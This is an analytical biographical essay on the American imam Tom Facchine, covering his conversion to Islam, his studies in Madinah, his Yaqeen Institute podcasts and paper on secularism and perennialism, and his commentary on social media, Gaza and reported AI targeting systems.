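# Tom Facchine: his religious education, his work at the Yaqeen Institute and his views on technology and AI

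## His path from political theory to Islamic law

Tom Facchine (pronounced fa-KEEN-ee) is an American imam, a convert to Islam, and Research Director of Islam and Society at the Yaqeen Institute for Islamic Research, a Muslim research and education organisation based in Texas. He studied political theory at Vassar College in New York State and then took a degree in Islamic law in Saudi Arabia. According to his Yaqeen Institute staff page, *Tom Facchine*, he works mostly on Islamic political thought and on "deconstructing contemporary ideologies".

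An imam leads prayer at a mosque and often teaches and counsels its members. A person formally becomes a Muslim by the shahada, declaring that there is no god but God and that Muhammad is his messenger. Sharia is the religious and moral law of Islam, covering worship, family, trade, inheritance and war. The human work of interpreting it is called fiqh, or jurisprudence. Tafsir is commentary on the Quran. Facchine came to love it as a student and now teaches it to school pupils.

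Nearly everything known about his early life comes from Facchine himself. He gave his longest account in *Sincerely, Tom Facchine*, an hour-long Yaqeen Institute talk-show episode, on 29 September 2022. The published transcript is machine-generated and unreliable on names (his own surname appears as "Fakini"), but the story is clear enough.

### From the church choir to Vassar

Facchine grew up within sight of the Philadelphia skyline. His mother, a Presbyterian, took him to church every Sunday, where he sang in the choir and went to Bible study. At about twelve, he stayed up at night trying to read the whole Bible. Even then, he thought that a few songs and a short talk once a week could not be all that God wanted. Monks appealed to him, though he did not plan to become one.

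He attributes his loss of faith partly to teenage rebellion and partly to politics. During a war between Israel and Lebanon, presumably the one in 2006, his pastor preached that Christians had a duty to support Israel. When he objected afterwards, she told him that Jews believed in the same God as Christians but Muslims did not. He knew this was wrong, and it soured him on the church. By the time he reached Vassar, in 2008, he guesses, he was an atheist and an anarchist who had marched in Philadelphia against the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

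At college he also lost confidence in his own politics. He came to see what he had most valued, including human rights and personal autonomy, as part of what he calls a "third wave of colonialism". In the first wave, he says, Western powers ordered the peoples of Africa and Asia to convert to Christianity. In the second they ordered them to modernise and, often, to adopt secularism. (He dates this wave to the "late 1900s", probably a slip, since the description fits the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth much better.) In the third they demand respect for human rights. His example is the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, which its supporters defended as a rescue of Afghan women from the Taliban. He says those supporters did not care about Afghan women, and that the language of rights made it easier to use violence for other ends.

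The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod made a good part of this case within a year of the invasion, in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002). She examined a radio address of 17 November 2001 in which Laura Bush, the president's wife, called the war on terrorism "a fight for the rights and dignity of women". Abu-Lughod argued that Bush blurred the Taliban's recent bans on women's work and schooling with malnutrition, poverty and ill health, which had separate causes, and so used Afghan women to justify the bombing. The article compares the speech with earlier cases from colonial Egypt and Algeria. Lord Cromer, Britain's ruler in Egypt, denounced the veil but did not support education for Egyptian women and opposed votes for women in Britain. In Algiers on 16 May 1958, rebellious French generals bused in a few thousand Algerian men, along with a few women whom French women solemnly unveiled,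 to show that Algerians wanted to stay French.

The historical half of Facchine's claim is well supported, because governments have more than once used the cause of Muslim women to justify conquest. His neat sequence is less well supported, because Cromer was using the cause of women in what Facchine would have to call the second wave.

This does not show that the rights are unfounded. Facchine does not quite say that they are, but he describes losing the ability to believe in them, and readers could easily draw that inference. Abu-Lughod does not draw it. In her later book on the same theme, quoted in a critical review, Los Angeles Review of Books' *Do Muslim Women Need Saving? by Lila Abu-Lughod*, she warns against dismissing these values as "mere instruments of new imperial interventions", since people around the world now hold them and argue in their terms. The reviewer goes further and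 argues that one can study the politics of rights and still keep the universal standard. That seems right. The charge that Cromer showed bad faith by opposing women's suffrage even depends on that standard, because it assumes that women's freedom matters.

The same inference would also count against Islam. Abu-Lughod notes that the Taliban forced one regional style of covering on every woman in the country as a religious duty. Facchine would surely say that this reflects on the Taliban, not on Islam. A defender of human rights can make the same argument about the people who invoked those rights in 2001.

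Still, someone who had treated rights as self-evident, and then learned how useful they had been to empires, has good reason to ask what they rest on. Facchine had no answer, and he describes the result as a vacuum that Islam later filled. Similarly, according to the summary of an April 2024 podcast, *The reason behind Imam Tom Facchine's journey to Islam* (Facchine and Butt, 2024), he worked through postmodernist deconstruction, which challenges claims to truth by exposing the history and interests behind them, and Islam emerged as a serious rival to Western theories of knowledge. But deconstruction can be applied to any doctrine, including Islam, so he also needed a positive reason to accept it.

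### Comprehensive guidance and the gym

He found one in the breadth of Islamic teaching. Christianity, as he had known it, gave up the law of Moses and asked for little beyond kindness and prayer, so its thinkers had to struggle to get a theory of just war out of the scriptures. Islam had rules for sales and commercial contracts, for dividing an inheritance, and for when and how to fight. It also seemed to him to address both personal conduct and the structure of society, which he had only seen treated separately. His church had talked about the individual, while the anarchists and communists he knew talked about power and social structure but, he says, led chaotic private lives.

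From this he argues that every religion claims to be universal, and that a universal religion has to serve all of humanity ("horizontally") and every age until the day of judgment ("vertically"). Such guidance must deal with everything important that people do, including economics, law and war as well as private conduct. Islam covers these subjects, so Facchine concluded at the time that he had to take it seriously and study it. His argument justifies that conclusion, but it doesn't show that Islam is true. Even if true guidance for all people would have to be comprehensive, comprehensive guidance could still be false.

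The premise is also open to dispute. A few general principles might serve all ages better than detailed rules about trade, because trade changes. Muslim jurists derive rulings on new cases from old texts, using methods set out in usul al-fiqh (the principles of jurisprudence), a discipline Facchine later studied. If derivation is respectable there, his complaint that Christian thought on war is "very derivative" loses most of its force, and the remaining difference is how much material each scripture gives the jurist or theologian. Breadth alone doesn't distinguish Islam either, since Jewish law also regulates commerce, diet, inheritance and war. Facchine could fairly reply that Jewish law does not claim to bind all humanity, but his argument would then depend heavily on Islam's claim to universality, which needs support of its own.

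His third reason was that he liked the precision of Islam's requirements. As a boy he had thought that church asked too little. Islam required him to pray five times a day, within periods set by the position of the sun, after washing in a particular way, and it restricted what he could eat. He explains the attraction by recounting a conversation with a man from upstate New York who was considering Islam but was drawn to Taoism and Buddhism. The man wanted to pray when and how he pleased, for example by sitting in the woods or swimming in a river. Because the man looked athletic, Facchine asked him what would happen if he went to the gym only when he felt like it. The man agreed that the benefits would be scattered. Facchine then asked about skipping the gym and taking a walk, which would be a little exercise but no substitute.

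In this comparison, the prescribed prayers are like going to the gym, and contemplation in the woods is like going for a walk, which is a welcome addition. Facchine argues that a worshipper also needs a programme that comes from outside, because anyone who sets his own has a conflict of interest when he feels lazy. The worshipper is the one who benefits, since God does not need anyone's prayers, just as a friend who wakes you at five for the gym gains nothing by it. This is a persuasive account of why discipline helps, and it explains a good deal about Facchine. But it gives him no reason to choose Islam in particular, since a monastery would also have given him fixed hours and an outside rule.

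### The conversion and its date

Facchine began practising Islam before he said he believed in it. He spent a semester in Turkey, learned to pray and tried fasting, and found that both did him good. In his last semester at Vassar he took a course called, as he remembers it, "Islamic autobiography". One of the assigned writers had converted to Islam, left it, and described urinating on a copy of the Quran. Facchine said in class that this was disrespectful and wrong, and the teacher, by his account, asked whether they should issue a fatwa (a legal opinion) to have the writer killed. He failed the course and says he is proud of the F. This is only his side, and he does not say what work the grade was for. He says the episode pushed him closer to Islam because he saw it as an example of the colonial attitude.

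After his son was born, he decided that he could not guide a child while praying as a Muslim and believing what Muslims believe without calling himself one. Ten weeks after the long interview, Facchine (2022) gave a much shorter account in *Accepting Islam in 3 Phases*. He named three phases: his first reading of the Quran, which seemed to speak directly to him, then his experiments with prayer, then the birth. He left out colonialism and commercial law. The two accounts are compatible, but the difference suggests that the political argument made him open to Islam, and that experience and a new responsibility led him to convert.

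Facchine's biographers date his conversion to 2010. Yaqeen Institute's *Tom Facchine*, an older staff biography, says he converted that year "as he was finishing his BA", and Facchine and Butt also give 2010, with the BA following in 2011. Facchine, however, says that he made the formal shahada after he graduated. The most likely explanation is that he privately decided to convert in 2010, since he says he did not know then that there was such a thing as a shahada. But he places the decision in his final semester, so 2010 works only if he finished his courses that December and received the degree the next year, or if the biographers mean some earlier step.

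Facchine made the shahada, the formal declaration of faith, after the Muslim professor who had first introduced him to Islam called from Philadelphia and told him to come and do it. At a mosque in the west of the city, someone led him down to a dark basement and heard his declaration. He never learned the person's name or heard from them again. He now tells other Muslims that converts usually need support more than information.

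### New Jersey, then Madinah

For about two years after college he lived with his parents and waited tables. He attended Friday prayers at a mosque in southern New Jersey for a couple of months before anyone greeted him, which suited him at the time. He eventually met its imam, John Starling of Cherry Hill, a convert and graduate of the Islamic University of Madinah, who became his first real mentor. As Facchine grew stricter in his practice, he came to feel that restaurant work was wrong, mainly because of the alcohol, and he quit without another job to go to. Later he worked ten-hour days on organic vegetable farms, including through a summer Ramadan, when he went without food or water in daylight. He counts those two choices as the main sacrifices of his religious life.

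According to the older Yaqeen Institute biography, he also founded and ran youth groups in two communities, and had directed the Ramadan Academy, an after-school programme at a mosque in Cherry Hill, "for the past two years". He was close to finishing his degree in Madinah at the time, according to the same page, so those two years must have overlapped with his studies there. Presumably he ran the programme from a distance or during holidays.

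Starling suggested Madinah and offered a letter of recommendation. The university admitted Facchine in 2015, and he stayed until 2020. Its College of Sharia opened in 1961 with 85 students and now has more than 7,500, according to Islamic University of Madinah's *About us (College of Shariah)*. The college trains specialists in Islamic law within the Sunni tradition, and its stated aims include developing students' skill in jurisprudence (fiqh), applying it to contemporary questions, and taking account of disagreement. Islamic University of Madinah's *Colleges* lists separate colleges for the Quran, hadith (the reported words and deeds of Muhammad) and creed. The departments of law and judicial studies were part of the College of Sharia until the university made them a separate college during Facchine's time there. The College of Sharia still centres on fiqh and its principles, but Islamic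 University of Madinah's *Programs (College of Shariah)* also lists Islamic economics at graduate level, a range close to the breadth that had impressed him at Vassar.

In *Unforgettable Stories From Hajj*, Facchine (2026) tells of a woman who worked in an alcohol factory and wanted to pay for her father's Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. Because her wages came from a forbidden trade, she asked Facchine's professor of usul al-fiqh what to do. The professor told her to pay for the journey and to ask God at the Kaaba for lawful income. Facchine offers this as a story about God's provision, but it also gives some idea of how his teachers reasoned. The professor gave the woman a way to proceed when he could simply have told her that her money was tainted.

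Facchine began with night classes in the university's Arabic institute and lived across the city from the campus. In *Medina Story*, he recalls setting out with friends in the dark for the dawn prayer at the Prophet's Mosque, about an hour's walk away, and says that a driver picked them up every time and never asked for money. Facchine had little money himself. He taught English, guided visitors round the mosque and made the Hajj three times as a junior helper for tour companies, partly for the income. He also spent four years in a tafsir class at the mosque that covered about half the Quran. Its teacher, a Sheikh Abdullah whose full name is unclear in the machine transcript, digressed from the text to talk about his listeners' spiritual state, and disliked hearing pious people pray for the guidance of others when they could attend to their own. In *Medina Stories #07*, Facchine explains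 that a university professor taught him the closer kind of reading he prefers, which examines why the Quran uses one word rather than another, or why two passages put the same things in a different order. According to the podcast Sultans and Sneakers, he earned a chaplaincy certificate in 2019 from a programme run by the Prophet's Mosque and his BA in Islamic law in 2020.

The biggest change Facchine reports is in his view of how much diversity Islam allows. He had arrived with a convert's suspicion that there was one correct way to do things. In *Medina Stories #04*, he says the boundaries turned out to be much wider than he had supposed, but that a religion without any could not be told apart from something else. He is speaking mainly of practice and law, and less of theology. (The transcript has "I'm talking about 50", where he almost certainly said "fiqh".) He gives no example of a view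 that he used to think out of bounds and now accepts, so it is hard to judge how much his view changed. He adds that finding the boundaries takes an education, and that Muslims who lack one should pray, be good to their neighbours and leave the question to those who have studied.

He recognizes a problem with that advice. Asked in the Yaqeen Institute interview how an ordinary Muslim can tell which scholar teaches Islam correctly, he replied that it is impossible, because judging the teacher requires the knowledge one has come to learn. He recommends choosing by character and looking for someone honest and humble. This is a sensible way to avoid frauds, but honest and humble scholars also disagree about where the borders lie.

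In Madinah he kept a notebook of his own unanswered questions, mostly about matters that trouble modern readers, such as the chapters on slavery in the law books and the permission for a man to have several wives. He put them to scholars he respected, including visitors to the city. If an answer did not satisfy him, he thanked the scholar, left the question in the notebook and asked another scholar. He says he was willing to wait because he accepted the religion's fundamentals and could see its effect on his life, and because some things only make sense after a few more years.

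Students of any large subject have to work this way, and it is more honest than pretending to be satisfied. But the questions in his notebook arose from the same comprehensive law that had attracted him, and a religion's rules on slavery need to be justified. Facchine does not say which questions he eventually crossed out, or whether any answer could have made him reconsider the fundamentals.

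## His work as imam, teacher and research director

### From Utica to the Yaqeen Institute

After Madinah, Facchine went to work in Utica, a small city in upstate New York. By September 2022 he was imam and programme director of its mosque, Utica Masjid, and part-time chaplain at nearby Hamilton College. He also taught tafsir online to middle-school pupils at Legacy International Online High School. In an interview with the Yaqeen Institute that month, he described converts who were facing eviction, behind on their bills or living in abusive relationships. He said that ordinary members of the mosque have to become their new family.

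He already had a larger project in mind. He thought Muslims had paid too little attention to the political side of Islam, and that it held solutions to many of North America's problems if someone would work them out and explain them. He said he lived in "a society where you get to argue your case", and he believed in doing so.

The Yaqeen Institute gave Facchine a place to do this work. Omar Suleiman, an American imam, founded it in 2016, according to the encyclopedia article *Omar Suleiman (imam)*, and was still its president in April 2026, when he appeared in WBUR's *Imam Omar Suleiman reflects on the rise in Islamophobia* (2026). The institute aims to bring academic and "Islamically-credible" scholarship to a wide public through podcasts, animations and lessons. It also speaks of "dismantling doubts" and "nurturing conviction" in the podcast description printed with its *The Multi-Million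 Dollar War on Islam*. A university department of religion would not describe its work that way. Yaqeen's researchers may disagree about many things, but the institute treats the truth of Islam as settled.

Yaqeen Institute announced his appointment on 10 March 2023 in *Introducing Imam Tom Facchine, Research Director of Islam and Society* (2023). The institute wanted his help with "contentious societal issues impacting the faith of Muslims". He was still interested in secularism, European colonialism, feminism and political theory, the subjects of his college years, but he now approached them from within Islam.

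At first he kept his other jobs, and his title at Utica was resident scholar. As of December 2026, the Yaqeen Institute's *Dogma Disrupted* page still lists him as research director and as an instructor at Legacy, where he now teaches Islamic history as well as tafsir. It omits Utica and Hamilton, as did his staff biography in September 2025. *Imam Tom Facchine*, his contributor page on the British Muslim website Islam21c, still lists both, but its wording closely follows the older Yaqeen biographies. He has probably given up the two posts, though their omission from the Yaqeen pages doesn't prove it.

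### One paper and seventy-eight videos

In September 2025, his staff page at the Yaqeen Institute listed one paper and 78 videos. The paper, published on 13 September 2023, is about perennialism, the view that the great religions express one underlying truth. He had promised it in the 2022 interview, where he said it had been "haunting" him. The institute gives its length as 54 minutes and has also released it as a recording with an AI-generated voice, in *Research Made Audible*.

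During the same months he made Dogma Disrupted, a podcast in which he interviewed specialists about modern beliefs. Yaqeen Institute lists a trailer dated 3 May 2023 and 17 episodes dated between 15 May and 13 October, which together run to almost 23 hours. Five episodes are about sexuality and gender, three are about secularism, and the rest cover subjects including human rights, atheism and the mental health industry. His five articles for Islam21c each take a minute or less to read and appear to be notices for recorded conversations.

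Most of what Facchine publishes is broadcasting, and some of it presents other people's research. On one programme, according to the Yaqeen Institute, Osman Umarji and Mohamed Abu Taleb discussed the institute's new report on the lives of imams in North America. Only one paper lets readers check Facchine's reasoning against footnotes, and the rest of his published work is spoken. A research director may also commission and edit work that doesn't carry his name, so the number of papers may not reflect all of his work.

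### Worldviews, and an episode on secularism

Yaqeen Institute's podcast *Dogma Disrupted* is based on Facchine's idea of a worldview, by which he means the basic assumptions, often unnoticed, from which a person's opinions follow. "Every belief and opinion we have is rooted in one worldview or another," he says in the trailer. A Muslim may therefore hold an opinion that seems like common sense, or even Islamic teaching, but comes from outside Islam. Facchine wants to identify such opinions and replace them with Islamic ones.

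He does this in Yaqeen Institute's *The Truth About Separating Church and State* (2023), the ninth episode, with Zara Khan, a political theorist who specialises in secularism (the view that religion should not govern public life and the state). He begins with the common view that secularism is a neutral arrangement that lets people with different beliefs get along. In the usual account, Europeans killed one another over religion until secularism confined the churches to private life.

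Facchine and Khan then discuss what secularism assumes about religion. Khan says that it treats religion and its absence as "twins" of equal value, which is already a claim against religion. Facchine answers more cautiously that this is at the very least a metaphysical position, as open to criticism as any other. His version is better because anyone who holds that God's commands have no bearing on legislation has taken a view about those commands, which a believer may dispute, but that view need not be hostile to religion.

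Facchine and Khan spend more than twenty minutes on the history of secularism. The Catholic Church had taught that salvation came through its sacraments, and the Protestant reformers shifted the emphasis towards grace and the individual conscience. Facchine stresses this because it means secularism grew partly inside the church and atheists did not simply impose it from outside. Khan then covers the Renaissance, when Machiavelli revived the Roman goddess Fortuna to explain politics, and the Enlightenment, when in her account observation and reason became the only accepted ways of knowing. She borrows a summary from the Malaysian philosopher Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas, in which rulers stop needing sacred approval, nature loses its spiritual meaning, and values no longer depend on God.

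Facchine adds his own theory, which he says is off script. He wonders whether the Christian doctrine that God became a man began to move sovereignty down from God to Christ, then to the pope, and eventually to the state. Khan calls the idea fascinating but says she knows too little about Christian doctrine to judge it. It can't be the whole explanation, since Orthodox Christians have believed in the incarnation for just as long and their history went differently. Khan is also sometimes imprecise about dates, and places Luther "at the turn of the millennia", about five hundred years too early.

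Khan contrasts all this with an Islamic view of history and nature. She says Enlightenment thinkers expected endless progress, whereas the Quran describes a religion already complete, civilisations that rise and fall, and a world returning to God. (She places the verse about completion in the second chapter of the Quran, but it is in the fifth.) Francis Bacon and others spoke of nature as something to subdue, but Muslims believe that on the day of judgment an animal will testify against the person who mistreated it.

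The contrast is attractive, but the opinion they started from was about how people who disagree can live together, and its European origin does not refute it. Ideas can work outside the place they came from, as algebra from Baghdad does in Paris. The clip that opens the episode includes a more direct answer, the claim that life has been "a lot bloodier" since religion stopped organising society. If true, that would count heavily against the usual story. But modern governments have also had machine guns and much larger populations to conscript, and Facchine notes in the perennialism paper that parts of Germany lost half their people in the Thirty Years' War.

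### An-Na'im's case for a secular state

Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born law professor at Emory University in Atlanta, had argued years earlier that Muslims in particular need a secular state. He had lived without one in Sudan. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Muslim reformer's 'heresy'*, the country executed his mentor in 1985 and he had to flee. He says he needs a secular state to follow Sharia "out of my own genuine conviction and free choice", in a passage quoted in *A Governing Shari'a*, First Things' review of his book *Islam and the Secular State*.

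By a secular state he means one that takes no side on religious doctrine. He still thinks Sharia should guide how Muslims live. In DW's *'Islam is in a transformative process'*, he argues that no government can turn Sharia into a code, because it depends on interpretations that people adopt through their own conviction. If a parliament enacts one interpretation, citizens who comply are obeying parliament. In Reset DOC's *Secular State and Civic Reason*, he concludes that Muslims have a religious obligation to resist the idea of an Islamic state.

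This argument starts from the Muslim belief that an act's worth before God depends partly on niyyah, the intention behind it, so it does not depend on the European history that Facchine and Khan criticise. Facchine shares this belief. In the 2022 interview, he said that the faith of someone who had not come to Islam on their own and was only pretending would be "literally worthless" before God.

An-Na'im has a strong case against compulsory worship and a weaker one against ordinary laws with a religious source, such as those governing commerce. A law against cheating customers protects them whatever the merchant intends, and rules of that kind were part of what drew Facchine to Islam. An-Na'im could reply that jurists disagree about contracts too, so the state would still be choosing among interpretations of God's will. That is true, but every state has to choose some law of contract, and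 taking a rule from scripture does not make it coercive in a special way.

Facchine relies on state neutrality more than the episode with Khan suggests. Elsewhere in the series, he and his guests discuss the religious rights of Muslim pupils in American schools and object to rules that stop parents from withdrawing children from lessons on gender. He would presumably say that those lessons already teach a creed. If so, he is objecting that the schools have failed to be neutral, which only makes sense if neutrality is worth having.

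### Perennialism, and Nasr's answer

*Are All Religions the Same?* (2023), Facchine's paper on perennialism, uses the same method at greater length. It opens with Martin Lings, whose biography of Muhammad is often read in Muslim book clubs. In a less familiar book, Lings compared the great religions to mountain ranges, each with its own snowy peaks of sainthood. Facchine objects that this makes Islam one valid religion among several. He distinguishes perennialism, the view that one truth is found in several places, from universalism, the view that there are several truths. Traditionalists such as Lings are perennialists who also think that the truth was easier to find in the past.

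Facchine relies mainly on Mark Sedgwick, a historian of these movements, for the history. The paper cites three of Sedgwick's books, and in 2022 Facchine said he had read two of them for it. In the fifteenth century Marsilio Ficino, a Christian admirer of Plato, wanted to explain how a pagan could have known so much. He proposed that sacred knowledge had passed from Moses and Zoroaster to Plato through a line of sages, which historians no longer believe existed. To explain the Greeks' many gods, later writers suggested that the wise had secretly taught one God and left the others to ordinary people. Perennialists could then set aside any awkward doctrine as exoteric, part of a religion's outer form, and keep the esoteric truth within.

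The European wars of religion then made exclusive claims to truth look dangerous. Perennialism let people give up Christianity's exclusive claim to truth while still defending religion in general. René Guénon and the other Traditionalists stopped asking how the truth had been passed down and concentrated on what it was. Facchine puts them in the nineteenth century, but Guénon's books belong to the twentieth. Sedgwick gives a similar history, from the Renaissance to Guénon and Aldous Huxley, in a lecture summarised in the Institute of Ismaili Studies' *Pluralism and Perennialism*. Facchine also argues that secularism has "conscripted" perennialism, because believers who think their creed is one version among many are easier to govern.

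His central objection rests on his belief that God has communicated what he wants, so sincerity isn't enough. Facchine compares the sincere worshipper who gets it wrong to someone who spends time and money on flowers for a spouse who is allergic to them. If religions were human attempts to reach God, several might partly succeed, and each of us could combine whatever helps.

He also divides revelation into information and instructions. God may give different communities different laws, and the Quran says that he did. But contradictory reports about reality, such as whether Jesus died on the cross, cannot all be true. Facchine adds that similarities between religions prove little by themselves, because errors spread as easily as truths. A perennialist also has no way to check what the hidden core contains. Facchine could claim that the secret teaching of every religion was atheism, and dismiss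 belief in God as a device for keeping order.

This last argument works well against anyone who claims to know a secret doctrine that most believers deny. The distinction between human effort and divine communication is a weaker objection, because many perennialists accept it. Seyyed Hossein Nasr, an Iranian-born philosopher whom Facchine names as a perennialist, believes that God revealed all the great religions. In his lecture chapter *Principal Knowledge and the Multiplicity of Sacred Forms*, Nasr says that their teachings are identical only at the level of the Absolute, God beyond every description. Below that level, they correspond but are not the same. He holds that no one may discard a rite or doctrine for merely human reasons, and that a person should in practice follow one religion.

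Facchine accuses perennialists of looking for a lowest common denominator, but Nasr himself attacks sentimental movements that reduce religions to their "least common denominator". He considers the result another step in the loss of the sacred. Secular governments may find Nasr's theology convenient, but he is an unlikely supporter of theirs, since he calls secularism the common enemy of the Abrahamic religions in *Islam's Cosmopolitan Vision*.

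Nasr uses the phrase "relatively absolute" to explain how followers of rival creeds can each believe fully in their own. He compares each religion to a solar system whose inhabitants rightly call their star the Sun, while someone with enough insight can see that there are other stars like it. Christ as the Word of God is absolute within Christianity, as the Quran is within Islam, but only God is absolute without qualification.

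This may make sense of devotion, but it doesn't settle whether the crucifixion happened. It also doesn't preserve what most Christians believe, since Nasr ranks the Trinity below the oneness of God and they would not. Facchine is right that the contradictions are real.

Whether God saves people outside Islam is a separate question. Here Nasr can cite the verse that Facchine most needed to discuss, Quran 2:62, which promises a reward to Jews, Christians, Sabaeans and "whosoever has faith in God and the Last Day and does right". Verse 5:69 nearly repeats the promise, and Facchine's paper discusses neither. He quotes 3:85, which says that God will accept no religion other than Islam, and anticipates the reply that "Islam" there could mean any surrender to God. He answers it with 4:115, which condemns whoever opposes the Prophet after guidance has become clear to him, but that condition seems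 to leave room for people to whom it never became clear. Exclusivists do have a reading of 2:62 and 5:69, for example that they concern people who lived before Muhammad's message reached them, but Facchine's scriptural case is incomplete without some such reading.

Facchine makes a good point about tolerance when he says that people can live peacefully with their neighbours without accepting their theology as valid, though many fear they can't. A Muslim can think a Christian badly mistaken about God and still treat him fairly, and Facchine thinks Islamic history offers a model for this. He says little about the laws or institutions that would secure fair treatment, which is the part An-Na'im cares about.

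### Gaza and American politics

The last episode of Dogma Disrupted, on 13 October 2023, was a conversation with Suleiman called *The Lies About Palestine*. Hamas had attacked Israel six days earlier, and Israel had begun bombing Gaza. Afterwards Facchine's programme became largely a commentary on the news. A January 2024 episode of his next series, Imam Tom Live, covered Elon Musk's position on Gaza, an attack on protesters at Columbia University and anti-Muslim incidents in India. In another episode, according to the Yaqeen Institute, he and Hatem Bazian of the University of California, Berkeley, discussed what they saw as an Israeli campaign to criminalise dissent in the United States.

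Facchine followed the 2024 presidential election closely. After Donald Trump won, Islam21c advertised a conversation with Facchine in which the result was described as an "important win for Muslims in the US", because America had "attached a political cost to genocide". Voters had punished the Democrats, but it is less clear what Muslims gained. By April 2026, WBUR was reporting Islamophobic rhetoric from senior members of Trump's administration and a sharp rise in anti-Muslim content online after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Facchine could not have foreseen all that, but voters gain little by punishing one party unless the other has a reason to treat them better.

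The old feed is now called Imam Tom Weekly and also carries the series Focal Point. In one episode of that series, he asks who profits from fear of Muslims. He had examined the assumptions behind opinions on Dogma Disrupted, but here he asks who paid to promote them. Money can explain why a message spreads, though a paid message may still be true. In another episode, according to Yaqeen Institute's *Imam Tom Weekly, a Yaqeen podcast*, he discusses a leaked opinion poll that Israel had commissioned and raises questions that extend to media empires and the cloud contracts of large technology companies.

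## How he came to speak about technology

Technology has never been Facchine's speciality. Yaqeen Institute's *Technology* page lists talks and papers by several of his colleagues but none by him. Zara Khan, his guest on the secularism episode, wrote the page's paper on smartphones, and Omar Suleiman gave the sermon on ChatGPT. Facchine usually brings up technology while discussing other subjects, such as raising children, bad habits or the war in Gaza.

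Facchine's earliest talk on technology may be *Muslim Parents Need To Be Intentional*, an undated recording that was online by July 2024. In it he answers a parent who asked how to keep young children away from phones and tablets when schools hand them out. He replies that an hour or two of use in a classroom is no reason to allow a private device in the bedroom at all hours. He remembers when a family had one computer, in the living room, where anyone might come in and see what you were doing. (The machine transcript has "combusting on you", presumably "come busting in on you".) He recommends that a family share one tablet, and he tells parents to be willing to be unpopular.

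Facchine's first known discussion of Israel's use of artificial intelligence to choose targets in Gaza came in November 2025, two years after press reports about it began. He may have mentioned it in passing in 2024 on his news programme, *Imam Tom Live*, but none of the titles of the 16 episodes dated between 8 May and 12 November that year refers to AI or any other technology. Two of the episodes are about influencers, so he was already thinking about social media, or at least about the people who are famous on it.

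That winter he made seven episodes based on *Atomic Habits*, James Clear's bestselling book on self-improvement. Several of them pair the book with a short chapter of the Quran. His talk on doomscrolling followed soon afterwards, and it urges listeners to become "1% better" every day, Clear's best-known advice. Facchine does not say that the episodes led to the talk, but the order suggests that he first treated social media as a bad habit and only later as a political issue.

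### Doomscrolling

Doomscrolling is the habit of scrolling endlessly through a feed, especially one full of bad news. *Doomscrolling is Rewiring Your Brain* (Facchine, 2025), a talk of under four minutes published on 5 February, begins with the TikTok dance. People film themselves dancing and post the video for the whole world to see, which is fairly new. Facchine argues that what viewers see on their phones affects them, even though they think of the phone as a way of looking out at other people and the news. In his words, "every window out is also a window in to you". Once something looks normal, it becomes a possibility for viewers and the people around them, and they feel a subtle pressure to join in.

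Facchine thinks adults are nearly as impressionable as children, though they tend to think they are immune to such influence. He notes that nobody wants a five-year-old to see gruesome or explicit things, and that a six-year-old with a cigarette is disturbing partly because the child must have seen someone smoke to get the idea. He points out that adults, too, pick up slang from the internet.

He concludes that Muslims should approach everything they watch, hear and say with the same intention they bring to prayer. They should also choose friends by asking what the friendship will do to their souls, since a friend can make lying seem normal or can make them better. In his view, anyone who doesn't choose leaves the choice to the algorithm and the advertisers. "There's no neutrality. This is a moving train," he says, which sounds borrowed from the title of a memoir by the radical historian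 Howard Zinn.

Facchine says nothing about the brain in *Doomscrolling is Rewiring Your Brain*. He cites no study and describes no mechanism, and he argues from morals and everyday observation. In its programme note, the institute gives "brain-rot", the word of the year for 2024, as the occasion for the talk, and adds that scrolling is "slowly chipping away at our mental clarity, focus, and time". That claim is about attention, which Facchine barely discusses. He may not have chosen the title. The title of his talk three months later, *How Music Impacts Your Brain* (Facchine, 2025), also refers to the brain, but the closest he comes to neuroscience in it is the word "plasticity".

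The moral argument depends on exposure working the way he says, not on neuroscience. In the music talk, he remembers a non-Muslim couple whose friend suggested a popular song for their wedding without noticing that it was about adultery. He takes this to show that people who sing along become a "vessel" for the message. It could equally show that people sing words without taking them in, and he doesn't say that the song led anyone to be unfaithful. Exposure can also have the opposite effect. Millions of people watched videos of the bombing of Gaza, and by Facchine's account this turned them against the war.

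Facchine gives children rules about bedrooms and shared tablets but only advises adults to be intentional. That advice is weak if adults are as impressionable as children, because they would presumably need some of the same protection. When he compared prayer to the gym, he had recognized that a lazy worshipper is poorly placed to set his own rules, and the same is true of an adult with a phone in bed at midnight.

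In his talk on music, Facchine, who was a musician before he became a Muslim, contrasts someone singing a folk song to his relatives at harvest with executives in a boardroom working out what will "hit on your desire" and keep you buying. Unlike the relatives, who know the singer, the executives' customers don't know who chose the song for them or why.

### Amazon, Gaza and the doorbell

By November 2025 he was naming companies. *Amazon's Kill System & the Network Behind Sami's Detention* (Facchine, 2025), a 57-minute episode of Focal Point published on 26 November, is mostly about pro-Israel media owners and the activists who campaigned against Sami Hamdi, a British commentator whom US immigration officers had detained. About three minutes of it are about Amazon. The same episode appears in the podcast feed *Imam Tom Weekly* under a title that doesn't mention the company.

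Facchine brings up Amazon while discussing the press. He argues that Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and owns the *Washington Post*, has a commercial reason to go easy on Israel. In 2021 Amazon and Google won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud storage, processing and AI tools. Facchine says that Amazon therefore provides "the infrastructure for genocide". He also suggests that Israel is Amazon's "top customer", which can't be right on these figures. Amazon's cloud business took in more than $100 billion in 2024, so the whole contract would be about one per cent of a year's sales even if Google got nothing.

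His claims about what the technology did are more serious. He says that the AI programs Lavender and Gospel "were reported to generate kill lists of individual target recommendations", and there were such reports. The Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* cites a joint report of November 2023 in which +972 Magazine and Local Call called Israel's targeting operation a "mass assassination factory". Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises a later +972 investigation, which reported that the military used an AI-driven "kill list" to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input. The investigation also reported that military personnel ignored a 10% false positive rate and bombed alleged militants in their homes with unguided bombs. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,000 people were on it by mistake.

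Facchine treats two different systems, Gospel and Lavender, as one. Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people by their suspected ties to armed groups, so only Lavender recommends individuals (Human Rights Watch, 2024). He leaves out a third tool, "Where's Daddy?", which would have suited his theme better than either. It is meant to determine when a target is in a particular place so that the military can attack him there.

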